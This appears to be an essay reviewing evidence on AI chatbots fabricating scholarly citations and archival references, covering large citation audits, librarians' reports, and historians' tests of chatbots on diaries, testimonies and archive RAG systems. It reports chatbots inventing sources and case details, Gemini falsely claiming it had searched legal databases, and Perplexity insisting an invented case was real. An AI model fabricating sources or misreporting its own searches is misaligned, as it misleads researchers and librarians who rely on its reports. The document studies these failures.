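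When reporters at the journal *Nature* checked suspicious references in 2026, they began with the link or DOI, an article's permanent identifier. If that did not lead to the cited work, they searched the web and then, if necessary, the cited journal's archive. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, reproduce a fabricated reference that shows why a quick look is not enough. A language model attributed a 2022 article on single-session treatments for mental health to Schleider, Abel and Weisz, and placed it on pages 351 to 378 of volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The three are real researchers who have published together, and Schleider has written about such treatments. The volume number fits the year, and the page numbers fit the volume. The DOI begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere.

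Each part of a fabricated reference can be plausible alone, so a librarian checks the parts against each other. The librarian can check whether the listed authors published anything together that year. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, gives an example of a fabricated reference that lists several prominent scholars who published nothing together in the year it gives. The librarian can also check what the journal printed on the cited pages. This is often the best test, because a different article on those pages rules out the cited one.

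In early 2026, a colleague of Jessica Waite, a librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, could not find two recent articles cited in a paper on bowel surgery and mental health. Waite opened the journal issues where they should have been and found different articles. A search for the rest of the list showed that 12 of the 14 references did not exist, according to Retraction Watch (2026), a news site about errors and misconduct in research. The paper's author, who had used AI tools while drafting, said that the wrong version had gone to the journal, and supplied a new list of 21 sources. Retraction Watch could confirm only four of them. A third list, of 25 sources, appeared to be real.

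A failed search does not always mean that a reference was invented. Law librarians writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel* point out that people have always mangled case citations, and that an experienced librarian can usually find the case despite a jumbled year or a misspelt name. Language models mangle references too. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, learned from an automatic alert that a dental journal had cited a paper of his that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors traced the error to a suggestion from ChatGPT, and the journal corrected the reference. A search for similar titles would have found the preprint, but a checker who looked only in *Nature* would have concluded that the reference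 was fabricated.

Finding the title in a search engine does not prove that the work exists. Google Scholar lists works that other papers cite, even when it has no copy of them. Five years before ChatGPT, Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) described a made-up article that had collected almost 400 citations. The checker needs to see the article itself, or at least its entry in the journal's table of contents.

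### Matching millions of references by machine

Software can do much of this work because published articles have titles, identifiers and large public indexes. Topaz, Roguin and colleagues used it to check 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and published the results in *The Lancet* in 2026 as *Fabricated citations*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. The software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the details in the citing paper. If they differed and several filters had not explained why, it searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a reference as fabricated if the title appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the title was real but the identifier was wrong.

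The software classed 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference. The share had grown to one in 458 by 2025, and for papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but a paper on urinary surgery had 18 out of 30.

The software's precision was 91 per cent, so about one in eleven of its flags was wrong. Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fabricated references it missed, as Practical Neurology notes. Correcting the count would require both figures, as with the model judges in the previous section. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references,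 says analysis* (2026), but said that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references and tracked how the share they could not match changed over time. They did not try to decide which individual references were fake. The references came from PubMed Central and three preprint collections: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

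The first search matched 95.1 per cent of the titles. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed entries that were not academic references and repaired titles that the software had extracted badly. After this, 1.54 per cent of the 111 million references, or 1.7 million, were still unmatched and went to a final search in Google Scholar. That is far too many to attribute to chatbots. Some were in journals that the databases do not cover, and others had formatting faults.

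The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier level as the normal rate of error and attributed the excess to fabrication by language models. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent on arXiv and 1.91 per cent on SSRN. Assuming that the trend continued to December, they estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections for 2025. On arXiv, the excess was higher in subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports their explanation.

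| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 2.5 million papers in four collections, January 2020 to August 2025 |
| References | 97.1 million that the software could verify | 111 million |
| What counts as fabricated | A title that appears in none of four databases | The rise in unmatched titles above the level before ChatGPT |
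| Result | 4,046 over the whole period | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 |
| Why it may be too low | It leaves out references without PubMed identifiers | It accepts a title that several papers cite, even if nobody has seen the work |
| Why it may be too high | About 9 per cent of flags are wrong | It includes anything else that made titles harder to match |

### Why the two rates are so far apart

Zhao and colleagues found a much higher rate of fabricated references than Topaz and colleagues, although their percentages look similar. Zhao and colleagues' 0.27 per cent for PubMed Central is a share of references, while Topaz and colleagues' 0.36 per cent, or one in 277, is a share of papers. Papers in both studies have about 50 references each, so Zhao and colleagues' rate implies nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues found about 51 per 10,000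 papers at the end of that year. Scaling up from a 10 per cent sample, Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years.

The use of identifiers is a likelier cause of this difference than subject or period. Both groups looked at the same archive at about the same time, so subject and period can't explain much of it. Topaz and colleagues started with 126 million references and could verify 97.1 million, so 23 per cent dropped out. An article invented by a model has no real identifier, so most of the fakes were probably among the references that dropped out. The software could catch a fake only if the fake carried a real article's identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suggested that publishers' systems had probably added many of these identifiers by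 matching each fake to the nearest real title.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by searching by title, but a title search can miss real articles. Some authors use a chatbot only to format their reference lists, and it may reword the titles. If the new wording differs enough from the original, a real article goes unmatched and adds to the excess. Cabanac's preprint could have been counted as either matched or unmatched.

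Checks by hand suggest that Topaz and colleagues' count is much too low. For Naddaf and Quill's article, the company Grounded AI used its software to rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references were, and the reporters examined the top 100. In 65, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. That is about one in 62 of the whole sample, even though the reporters did not check the other 3,900 or so. Topaz and colleagues' figure for the same year was one in 458. The comparison is rough because Grounded AI's sample covered all subjects and only five large publishers.

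Software also raised false alarms in the same exercise. Of the 100 most suspicious publications, 22 turned out to cite genuine works, and the reporters could not decide about 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English. *Testing Our Foundations* began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as fabricated, although its standard of proof was deliberately strict.

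Studies of single fields show an increase in references that match no existing work. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one such reference, most of them from 2025. At the main American conference on computing education, confirmed cases rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

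These rates are shares of all published references or papers, including those by authors who never used a chatbot, and some authors and editors remove fakes before publication. The rates therefore do not measure how often a chatbot's citation is fake. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, researchers asked models directly for references between 2023 and 2025, and the fabricated share ranged from 20 to 91 per cent. Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that most systems now search the web, so those figures do not describe current products either. Topaz and colleagues allow 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, so papers from early 2026 mostly reflect the chatbots of 2025.

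The audits show that a reference may be fabricated even if it appears in a journal article or credits a well-known author. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions and estimated that 85 per cent of the fabricated references remained. Real people credited in fabricated references on arXiv had, on average, 69 per cent more publications than those credited in comparable genuine references.

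### Why a missing archival record proves less

None of this software would help with the fabricated reference from Penmouth, the Harbour Board minute book HB/2/9. An archivist would start with the archive's finding aid, which describes a collection by listing its boxes, folders and sometimes single items, each with a reference code. Suppose the finding aid puts the Board's papers under HB and its minute books under HB/2, and lists six volumes, the last ending in 1879. The code HB/2/9 then has the right form but is not on the list.

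The 1887 volume's absence from the catalogue is suspicious, but there are innocent explanations. The volume may have arrived in a later deposit that nobody has catalogued. An archivist may have renumbered the series after a historian cited it, or the town council may have kept the book. The archivist would look in the register of new deposits, any old lists of codes and the uncatalogued boxes, and might write to the council. If none of these searches found the book, it probably would not exist, though it could also have been misplaced.

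A journal article is easier to check because it exists in many copies and has a known place. Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, says in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* that she can't definitively prove that an article doesn't exist, but she can say where a real one would be and that it is not there. A single letter may have no such place, because the finding aid's only entry may be "Correspondence, 1885–1890, one box", and the box may hold 300 letters that nobody has listed.

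A failed search is stronger evidence that an item is fake when the catalogue is more complete. Suppose readers ask for 1,000 items, of which 500 are real and 500 are fake. If the items are articles and the databases list 99 per cent of real ones, a search will fail for all 500 fakes and only 5 real articles, so an article that does not turn up is almost certainly fake. If the items are letters and the finding aids list 40 per cent of real ones, a search will fail for all 500 fakes and 300 real letters, so more than a third of the letters that do not turn up are real.

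Searching further takes staff time. When someone asked The Law Society's library for an explanatory memorandum to an act, which is a published document, the staff searched a parliamentary database, three legal databases, free websites and printed volumes. In Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia says it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record does not exist than to prove the same of a published work.

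### What archives and libraries report

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives historians of war and relief work use heavily, warns in its *Important notice* that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and other chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and platforms. Vergano gives two examples, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

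The ICRC also tells readers that being unable to find a reference does not mean the ICRC is withholding information. The citation may be incomplete, another institution may have the document, or a chatbot may have made up the reference. This advice is sensible because people might take a convincing code for a file the archive cannot produce as evidence of a cover-up.

The ICRC recommends that people looking for real references use its online catalogue, its archivists and published scholarship that cites its holdings. Older scholarship is safer. The audits cover journal articles and preprints, not archival footnotes, but they give some reason to check a reference found in scholarship from the past few years before ordering the file.

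The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT wrote 15 per cent of the reference questions it receives by email. Falls does not explain how the staff recognise a chatbot's writing. Only some of these questions include invented citations, to both published works and unique documents, so the share with false references must be lower than 15 per cent. The library plans to ask people to check their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and it expects to limit the time its staff spend on verification.

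The Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware has had a more mixed experience. In the post *AI for Archival Research?*, Hagley's reference archivist, McQuirter (2026), reports that chatbots have led researchers to collections they might otherwise have missed, but have also led them to request items that do not exist and new material that staff have not yet processed. McQuirter advises researchers to check every find in Hagley's databases, which cover finding aids, the library catalogue, digitised items and museum objects.

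This advice is harder to apply to unprocessed material, which may not appear in any of the four databases, just like an invented item. Only the staff can tell the two apart. For most readers the difference has no practical effect, because they can't see unprocessed material yet. But a historian who concluded that the chatbot had invented the collection would be wrong and might never ask about it again.

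These accounts are good evidence that the problem affects reading rooms, but they can't show how often it happens, because archivists hear from people whose search has failed and seldom from those whose chatbot gave them a correct code. None of the accounts records which model produced a false reference or whether it had searched the web, though the ICRC names the products.

### An invented case and eight chatbots

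McLaren and Rowe (2025), in *You're right to be skeptical!*, tested what chatbots do when the user supplies the false reference. They asked for a summary of *Johnson v Smith & Co*, a 2015 English Court of Appeal decision that they knew did not exist. Inner Temple Library's *Question-and-response experiment* (2025) gives the answers in full. It names the products but not the model versions.

Two of the eight chatbots gave no summary. The paid version of ChatGPT said it could not find the case and asked for more details, and Claude warned that it might make up details and recommended official databases. Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity, the free version of ChatGPT, and the free and paid versions of Gemini each supplied a dispute and a ruling.

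Four of the six chatbots invented much the same case, about lenders who paid brokers commissions without properly telling the borrower. They probably drew on *Johnson v FirstRand Bank*, a real and much-discussed 2024 decision on that subject, which Copilot and Perplexity both mentioned later. The free ChatGPT described a misleading property sale, and Meta AI a dishonest solicitor. In Meta AI's answer, the judges in a 2015 case applied a test from a 2016 Supreme Court decision, an error that a careful reader could catch without a law library.

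McLaren and Rowe then asked the six chatbots where the information came from. The free version of Gemini replied that it could not access legal documents. When asked next whether the case was made up, it answered yes and added that it had searched legal databases and found no record. These answers conflict, so a chatbot's description of its own search is poor evidence that it searched. The free version of ChatGPT first withdrew its summary but replied that the case was real and concerned something else. It then answered that the case was not real.

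Five of the six chatbots eventually agreed that the case was fictional, while Perplexity maintained that it was not. This agreement is limited evidence of honesty, because "Is this case made up?" is a leading question and McLaren and Rowe did not also ask it about a real case. A chatbot that simply goes along with a suspicious user would have given the same answer. The test used one false citation and one set of questions for each product, so it shows that these failures happened but can't show how often they happen.

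### Whether a chatbot can report that nothing exists

The statement in the ICRC's notice that chatbots always produce an answer and "cannot indicate that no information exists" is wrong if taken literally. The paid ChatGPT did not summarise the invented case in early 2025, and tools that can search do better still. In CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, researchers at a Princeton technology policy centre let GPT-5 search legal databases and the web repeatedly before it judged a citation. It caught every non-existent citation in their test.

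Models vary enormously in how readily they decline to answer when they don't search. Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has measured this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The company's *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

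The relevant measure here is the *hallucination rate*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent.

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, it was 4 per cent at medium effort and 11 per cent at high effort, so the effort setting matters as well as the model.

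A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest, at 8 per cent, and a model that refused every question would score zero. A model that knows a lot may still answer when it does not know. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the company's description suggests, about 12 per cent of its answers were wrong, which is more than half of the 21 per cent it did not get right. The ICRC's statement is a fair description of what some leading models often do when they do not know the answer, but not of what others do.

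AA-Omniscience, however, tests recall rather than archival search. Its questions have known answers, so an abstention means that the model lacks an answer that others have. A researcher who asks about a file in Geneva needs to know whether the archive has it, and even a model with a 4 per cent hallucination rate can't determine this from memory. A model that can search the catalogue is in much the same position as Marcyk with a missing article, and should make the same limited claim. It could answer a request for HB/2/9 by saying that the finding aid lists minute books only up to HB/2/6 and that the record office may have uncatalogued ones.

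## Historians comparing answers with documents they know

A catalogue search can show that a document exists, but checking a chatbot's claims about it requires reading it. A few historians have done this with sources they know well. Their comparisons show how particular errors arise, including some that citation recall and precision would miss, but each historian looked at only a handful of answers, too few to show how often chatbots go wrong.

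### A schoolgirl's diary and three chatbots

*AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes a test that began with a puzzling misquotation in a student's paper. Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, gives students a paragraph from the wartime diary of Setsuko S., a 16-year-old girl evacuated to the Japanese countryside, where she went to school and worked in an aircraft factory. She kept the diary as homework. Her family printed it privately in 2019, and Sand translated the paragraph from that edition. The text is not available online.

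Setsuko wrote the entry on 20 August 1944, more than a month after the battle for the island of Saipan ended with mass suicides by Japanese civilians. She was reacting to a newspaper. Japan had lost direct contact with the island, so its press was retelling and exaggerating American reports. Setsuko praised the dead as "fine Japanese, not to be shamed" and hoped to be no weaker than the women among them. Sand uses the paragraph to show how a girl far from the fighting learned about the war, and how newspapers influenced what she thought and wrote.

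The misquotation made Sand wonder whether a chatbot had acquired the translation. To find out, Sand asked Google's Gemini Pro, the standard version of ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what Setsuko had written in her diary about Saipan.

Gemini answered that she was a typist for a company on Saipan and that her diary began "Now begins our cave life". It described her watching American ships fill the horizon and moving from pride and duty to "profound disillusionment". ChatGPT quoted several invented lines. When Sand asked for sources, both added more false details. Gemini called the diary one of the most powerful civilian testimonies, and ChatGPT called it one of the most frequently cited. DeepSeek correctly answered that it knew of no "widely known public records or verifiable historical sources" for the diary.

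Sand's question did not mention the battle or place Setsuko on the island. She could have been a tourist there after the war, or a resident during the 30 years of Japanese rule before the battle. But most English writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle. Sand argues that a Japanese woman's name, a diary and the word "Saipan" were enough to lead both chatbots to the most common story.

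The "cave life" line is good evidence for this. It comes from the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier, who may have been on Saipan, and popular online accounts of the battle often quote it. Gemini attributed this well-known sentence to a little-known writer. A hasty reader who searched for it would find it in accounts of a real wartime diary and might take that as confirmation. The invented change of heart is worse, because Setsuko ended her entry with patriotic resolve, and a student who trusted Gemini would have learned nearly the opposite of what she wrote.

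Sand concludes that invention is fundamental to the design of generative AI. The test is too small to support this, and one of the three chatbots abstained. Artificial Analysis' hallucination rates also vary widely, which suggests that design and settings make a large difference. But the test did cover a diary that exists only on paper, which software in a large audit of web pages could not have compared with the answers.

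### What a summary leaves out

Jan Burzlaff, a historian of Nazi Germany at Cornell University, gave ChatGPT five testimonies that Holocaust survivors recorded in 1995 in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut, and had it summarise them. He published the results in the journal *Rethinking History* in 2025. ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can't Handle Holocaust Stories* and a press release on Scimex, *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, describe the study.

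One survivor, Luisa D., was seven when she fled into the Polish forests in 1942. When she was desperately thirsty, her mother cut her own finger with a stone and moistened Luisa's lips with the blood. ChatGPT's summary left this out. Another survivor, Samuel W., recalled taking 25 lashes in a camp without a groan and hearing a German officer praise him for it. According to ScienceBlog, ChatGPT could handle the facts but missed the psychological complexity of the scene. The memories of a third, Jacobo B., jumped between Kraków, the forests and the Austrian Alps, and ChatGPT sorted such memories into neat categories. Burzlaff's students liked this neatness and praised ChatGPT for finding themes such as "childhood in hiding".

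Burzlaff mainly criticises ChatGPT for omitting some things and smoothing over others, rather than for making false statements. A claim-by-claim check would miss these omissions, as it would with the answer that gave only Mr Pell's opinion of the harbour wall. A summary of Luisa's testimony could have perfect citation recall and precision without mentioning her mother's finger.

However, every summary leaves out most of its source, so an omission is a fault only if a good summary of the same length would have included the detail. Neither account mentions comparing ChatGPT's summaries with ones of the same length by another historian, which would help in judging the omissions. They also omit the version of ChatGPT, its instructions and the length of the summaries, all of which affect what gets left out. Burzlaff calls Holocaust testimony a "litmus test" and expects AI to distort subtler histories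 too. That is plausible, but five testimonies about extreme suffering are little evidence of how a model would summarise routine records, such as a harbour board's minutes.

Burzlaff (2026), in *The gap between facts and understanding*, describes a seminar in which students watch a survivor's video testimony and then give the transcript to an AI tool. One survivor spoke of a reunion with her brother in Auschwitz. The tool highlighted this as an emotional moment that must have comforted her. The student who had watched the video knew that the survivor had seen her brother on his way to the gas chambers. In Burzlaff's view, the tool identified the reunion correctly but got its meaning wrong. Its claim about comfort was also unsupported, since the survivor had not described any.

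Another student's tool described a survivor's tone as flat and detached. The student disagreed, citing changes in the survivor's hand gestures and facial expressions. A transcript is a poor guide to how someone spoke, so the model lacked the evidence it needed and should have abstained. A grader that compared the answer with the transcript would have lacked the same evidence.

Burzlaff designed the seminar so that students would run into failures like these, so the failures are not a fair sample. He also makes sure students first see the tools do something well. One tool identified a survivor's habit of repeating "no question about it" at moments of intense recall, which a listener might sense without being able to name.

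### Why an archive's answer is an interpretation

A transcript is only one of the things between an event and a chatbot's answer. Finn and Khosrowi (2026), in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, examine the whole process for archive assistants, which are RAG systems that answer questions from an archive's digitised documents. Their examples include the European Parliament's Archibot. The Parliament's website invited people "to chat directly with the Archive's documents", as if the documents held finished answers that a user only had to request.

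Finn and Khosrowi argue that people have shaped the material long before a user types a question. Even a dry administrative record may reflect what an institution wanted to show. Institutional habits and luck determine which papers survive, and staff then choose which to digitise. A scan or transcript can lose a change of ink or handwriting, and OCR can introduce errors. The assistant's search then selects a few documents, and the model writes an answer that emphasises some of their contents over others. The answer is therefore an interpretation, though an unintended one.

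Finn and Khosrowi cite a 2024 description of Archibot, in which each answer drew on at most ten documents. The system chose these from 75,000 quality-checked files, out of 1.5 million in the archive. On those figures, it could not use 95 per cent of the files, whatever the user asked.

Suppose the record office in Penmouth has digitised Anne Corrie's letter but not the surveyor's report. A user asks an assistant why the harbour wall fell. It answers that Mr Pell blamed the builder's stone and links to the letter, which fully supports this claim. But Mr Pell was a neighbour, and the user gets his opinion as the explanation because somebody scanned the family letters first. A historian would ask whether the surveyor ever wrote a report.

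Historians also select and interpret evidence, but Finn and Khosrowi argue that historians choose sources by criteria they can state, examine how reliable each source is and compare their findings with other research. Readers can also take a historian's known views into account, but they can't easily find out why a model used one document instead of another. Two people who ask a model the same question may get different answers. Finn and Khosrowi suggest that archives call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer, tell users how many documents it draws on and keep help with finding records separate from accounts of the past.

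They also consider the objection that people misunderstood archives long before chatbots existed. They reply that assistants, which are more opaque and error-prone than human experts, make this worse. The evidence for this is thin. Their source for the errors is a 2023 collection of ChatGPT's failures, which is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Their evidence of the public's misunderstanding is mainly online comments, such as one from a LinkedIn user who was glad to have history that was "not filtered, not opinionated". Their main argument would still apply to better models, because even a model that never misread a document could use only the documents that somebody had digitised.

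### Whether historical questions have a ground truth

Researchers need a set of right answers, often called the *ground truth*, to score a chatbot's answers for correctness. Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Lighthouse*, describe this idea as foreign to professional historians. They explain that historians expect to study the same subject from different perspectives, and accept that accounts which seem to contradict each other may all be true. Their team includes historians, librarians and computer scientists, and is building a chatbot for civil rights archives in South Carolina.

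To test its chatbot, the team separated objective questions, which have one clear factual answer, from subjective ones. For the subjective questions, three history graduate students wrote answers independently, a historian merged them, and another expert rated the result. One question was whether John McCray, a Black newspaper publisher, had needed to organise the Progressive Democratic Party in 1944. One student answered "Yes," another explained that the state's Democratic Party excluded Black people, and the third wrote "Not necessary, but effective."

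The merged short answer was that the party was essential to increasing Black political participation, which left out the third student's doubt. The expert gave this answer 3 for accuracy and 1 for comprehensiveness, and objected that it was too short. A longer version, which also called the party necessary, got 5 and 4. A chatbot graded against either version could lose marks for agreeing with the third student, one of the experts who contributed to the standard. The merged answer reasonably summarizes what most of the experts thought, but a low score against it may reflect disagreement among historians.

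*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) tests models with factual and revisionist accounts of historical events, relying on widely accepted scholarship to tell the two apart. But according to the paper, historians may dispute some of its labels, and no professional historians helped build the dataset or took part in the evaluation.

The objection has limits, because many questions people bring to an archive have one answer. Finn and Khosrowi concede in a footnote that a date or a list of who attended a meeting is fairly secure, though the surrounding context may be less so. For example, there is one answer to when Anne Corrie dated her letter, but not to whether the Harbour Board neglected the wall. Setsuko lived in the countryside and was not a typist on Saipan, so Gemini's version is an error under any theory of history rather than another valid perspective.

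The dispute also affects correctness more than support. Two historians may disagree about whether McCray needed a new party, yet agree that he argued for one in a particular editorial. The "according to" test requires agreement only on what he argued. It doesn't establish whether the answer drew on the right editorials or gave them the right weight. Burzlaff's complaints, and Finn and Khosrowi's, start with those questions.

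Models' scores on questions with clear answers can be a poor guide to how well they answer open-ended ones. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five tests of models' historical abilities and found that scores collapsed when tests moved from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Scores also fell when tests covered the whole world instead of the West, and when they excluded questions that might have been in the models' training data. Some of the drop on open-ended questions may come from the grading, since a grader using a short reference answer can mark down a good answer that takes a different view. Hutchinson concludes that historical reasoning is beyond even the leading models, but submitted the paper in November 2025, before the models of 2026 appeared.

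### Gains in transcribing and finding sources

Some historians who check models against documents have been impressed. In January 2025, Benjamin Breen of the University of California, Santa Cruz, published three such trials in his newsletter, Res Obscura, under the title *The leading AI models are now good historians*. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a passage of 16th-century Italian handwriting from a world map. Its transcription had about half a dozen errors, many of them from modernising the spelling, and none appreciably changed the meaning of a word. People need days or weeks of training to read even easy handwriting from this period.

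Breen then gave OpenAI's o1 model a page of medical recipes from Mexico in the 1770s. The model misread *phisica*, so its translation had the doctor declining to give a "poetic explanation" of the illness instead of a physical one. It also suggested that the page might date from the late 17th or early 18th century, which is at least several decades too early. But it pointed out something Breen had not noticed, an object on the chest of a drawn figure. The model described it as possibly a heart or medallion, while Breen thinks it is a portable medicine chest. He found even a wrong guess useful because it made him look again.

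In the third trial, Breen asked for bold new interpretations of the philosopher William James's remarks on Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician. He judged the results well informed but predictable, like the work of a class of graduate students. He thinks models tend towards the median view, which resembles Sand's complaint about the most common story. The tendency did less harm here because an unoriginal interpretation is easy to ignore, whereas the common story about Saipan replaced the facts of Setsuko's life.

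Willison (2025), in *The leading AI models are now very good historians*, points out that Breen supplied the original sources in every trial and was not testing the models' memory. This probably explains much of why Breen's results look so much better than Sand's, although the models and tasks also differed. Burzlaff's comparisons suggest that supplying the text does not solve every problem, since the model was given the testimony it summarized.

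Transcription can also introduce errors that a reader of the finished text can't easily see. In pilot tests on handwritten documents, Aydin and colleagues found that models able to read images produced fluent and broadly accurate transcripts but were less reliable on the names of people, organisations and places. The team chose instead to clean up its OCR text from 2018, even though the software had captured only two words of one printed page, because they preferred losing information to inventing it. A plausible wrong name is harder to spot than a garbled word in OCR text, and it could make it appear that someone attended a meeting when they didn't.

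Using a chatbot to find documents is less risky than relying on its answers. Finn and Khosrowi have doubts about the answers but see significant potential in searching an archive with ordinary questions, which can bring together documents that share a theme but no keyword or catalogue tag. McQuirter's report of such finds at Hagley supports this. A historian who uses a chatbot only to find documents will still read them, so a bad suggestion wastes some time but need not put an error into the finished work.

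## Measured tests of question-answering systems built on archives

Sand and Burzlaff each examined a handful of answers closely. People who build question-answering systems for archives usually test them on hundreds of questions instead and use software to mark the answers. This gives error rates, though the software's marking mistakes affect them. Most of the systems below date from 2026 but run on small or inexpensive models, so their scores are a better guide to which designs work than to what the strongest models can do.

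### From a scanned page to a cited answer

*Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), by Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues, reproduces a notice from an old Lausanne newspaper beside the text that Tesseract, a free OCR program, extracted from it. The notice invited butchers and bakers to bid to supply the canton's hospices. Tesseract misread *pain* (bread) as "paim" and *viande* (meat) as "viamde", and it turned the deadline, "22 Juin à midi" (noon on 22 June), into "22 Juin 4 midi".

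A keyword search for *viande* would now miss the notice. A search by meaning might still find it, because most of the other words are intact, but the model that writes the answer would then have to select noon or four o'clock as the deadline for bids. Even if the transcription were perfect, a reader from France would probably search for *appels d'offres*, the usual term for calls for tender, whereas the notice uses *soumissions*.

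Other OCR errors look normal. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues asked a RAG system whom the Visigothic king Witeric deposed. It answered "Liuva 11" because the OCR software had misread "Liuva II". A grader that compared this answer with the stored text would find full support for it. Readers can catch the error only by checking the page image, so a citation is much more useful if it opens the scan.

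Gómez Rey and colleagues also found that software turned the dagger that marks a date of death into the letter t and mixed up lines from neighbouring columns. Two of the tools they tried only copy text already stored in a PDF, so they returned nothing for scans without it. An archive that used one of these tools could count a document as digitised even though a question-answering system could never retrieve it.

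The page may also be missing from the system. The Lausanne library's website has more than 7.5 million scanned pages, while Konstantinidis and colleagues' system searches 500,000 pieces of text, a random sample from nine periodicals published between 1762 and 2001. If the butchers' notice had fallen outside the sample, the right response to a question about it would have been to abstain.

### Whether to correct the text first

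Language models can correct many OCR errors. To measure this, Konstantinidis and colleagues transcribed 94 extracts by hand and compared the machine versions with their transcriptions. Apple's OCR software had a word error rate of 12.3 per cent, which correction by Gemini 3 Flash reduced to 7.0 per cent. The best combination, Google's Document AI followed by Qwen3.7 Max, had an error rate of 4.9 per cent.

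The cleaner text made much less difference to the answers. The team wrote 384 questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered each one from the pieces of text the search found. With ten pieces per question, correcting the text raised the best design's average answer score from 63.6 to 65.9 out of 100. Adding search by meaning to keyword search raised the score more, from 56.2 to 61.4.

In the combined search, correcting OCR errors lowered the score for ranking the most relevant results first from 74.4 to 69.7. The corrected text scored higher, by 87.1 to 84.9, only after another model reordered the results. Konstantinidis and colleagues conclude that models can often understand text despite OCR errors, so correction matters less for answering questions than for producing a text that people will read.

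Three-quarters of the answer score depends on whether the facts agree with a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judges this even though it also wrote the answers. The rest depends on similarity of meaning. An answer with every fact wrong could still get 20 points for being close to the right subject, so the score is not the percentage of correct answers. The study does not explain where the reference answers came from.

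A more serious danger is that the correcting model changes the source's wording. Gómez Rey and colleagues told a small model, Qwen3 8B, to keep the original content exactly and fix only OCR errors. Their best transcriptions had 98.7 per cent character accuracy, and the model's corrections reduced this to 82.8 per cent. For example, it replaced the correct Latin word *possessores* with the Spanish *poseedores*. A search for the Latin word would then miss the passage, and a chatbot quoting the corrected text would attribute the Spanish word to the original document.

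Larger models follow such instructions better. In the Lausanne study, eight of the ten models reduced character errors with all five OCR programs. The exceptions were GPT-4o and the fairly small Qwen3 32B. But an error rate counts a garbled word and a plausible wrong one equally.

Duan and Guo (2026), in *HistoRAG*, leave the text alone and lower the rank of doubtful passages instead. Their system helps teachers to answer questions from 36 scanned volumes on the history of one region. As a model transcribes a page, it assigns a probability to each fragment of text that it writes. HistoRAG averages these into a confidence for each passage, *c*, between 0 and 1, and multiplies the passage's search score by

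0.5 + 0.5 × *c*⁴

A passage that the model read with a confidence of 0.9 gets a multiplier of 0.83. Under HistoRAG's scoring rule, that would move the passage from first place to thirteenth if the model had read all the others with full confidence. The passage stays in the index with its wording unchanged. Duan and Guo do not report how much this weighting improves the answers.

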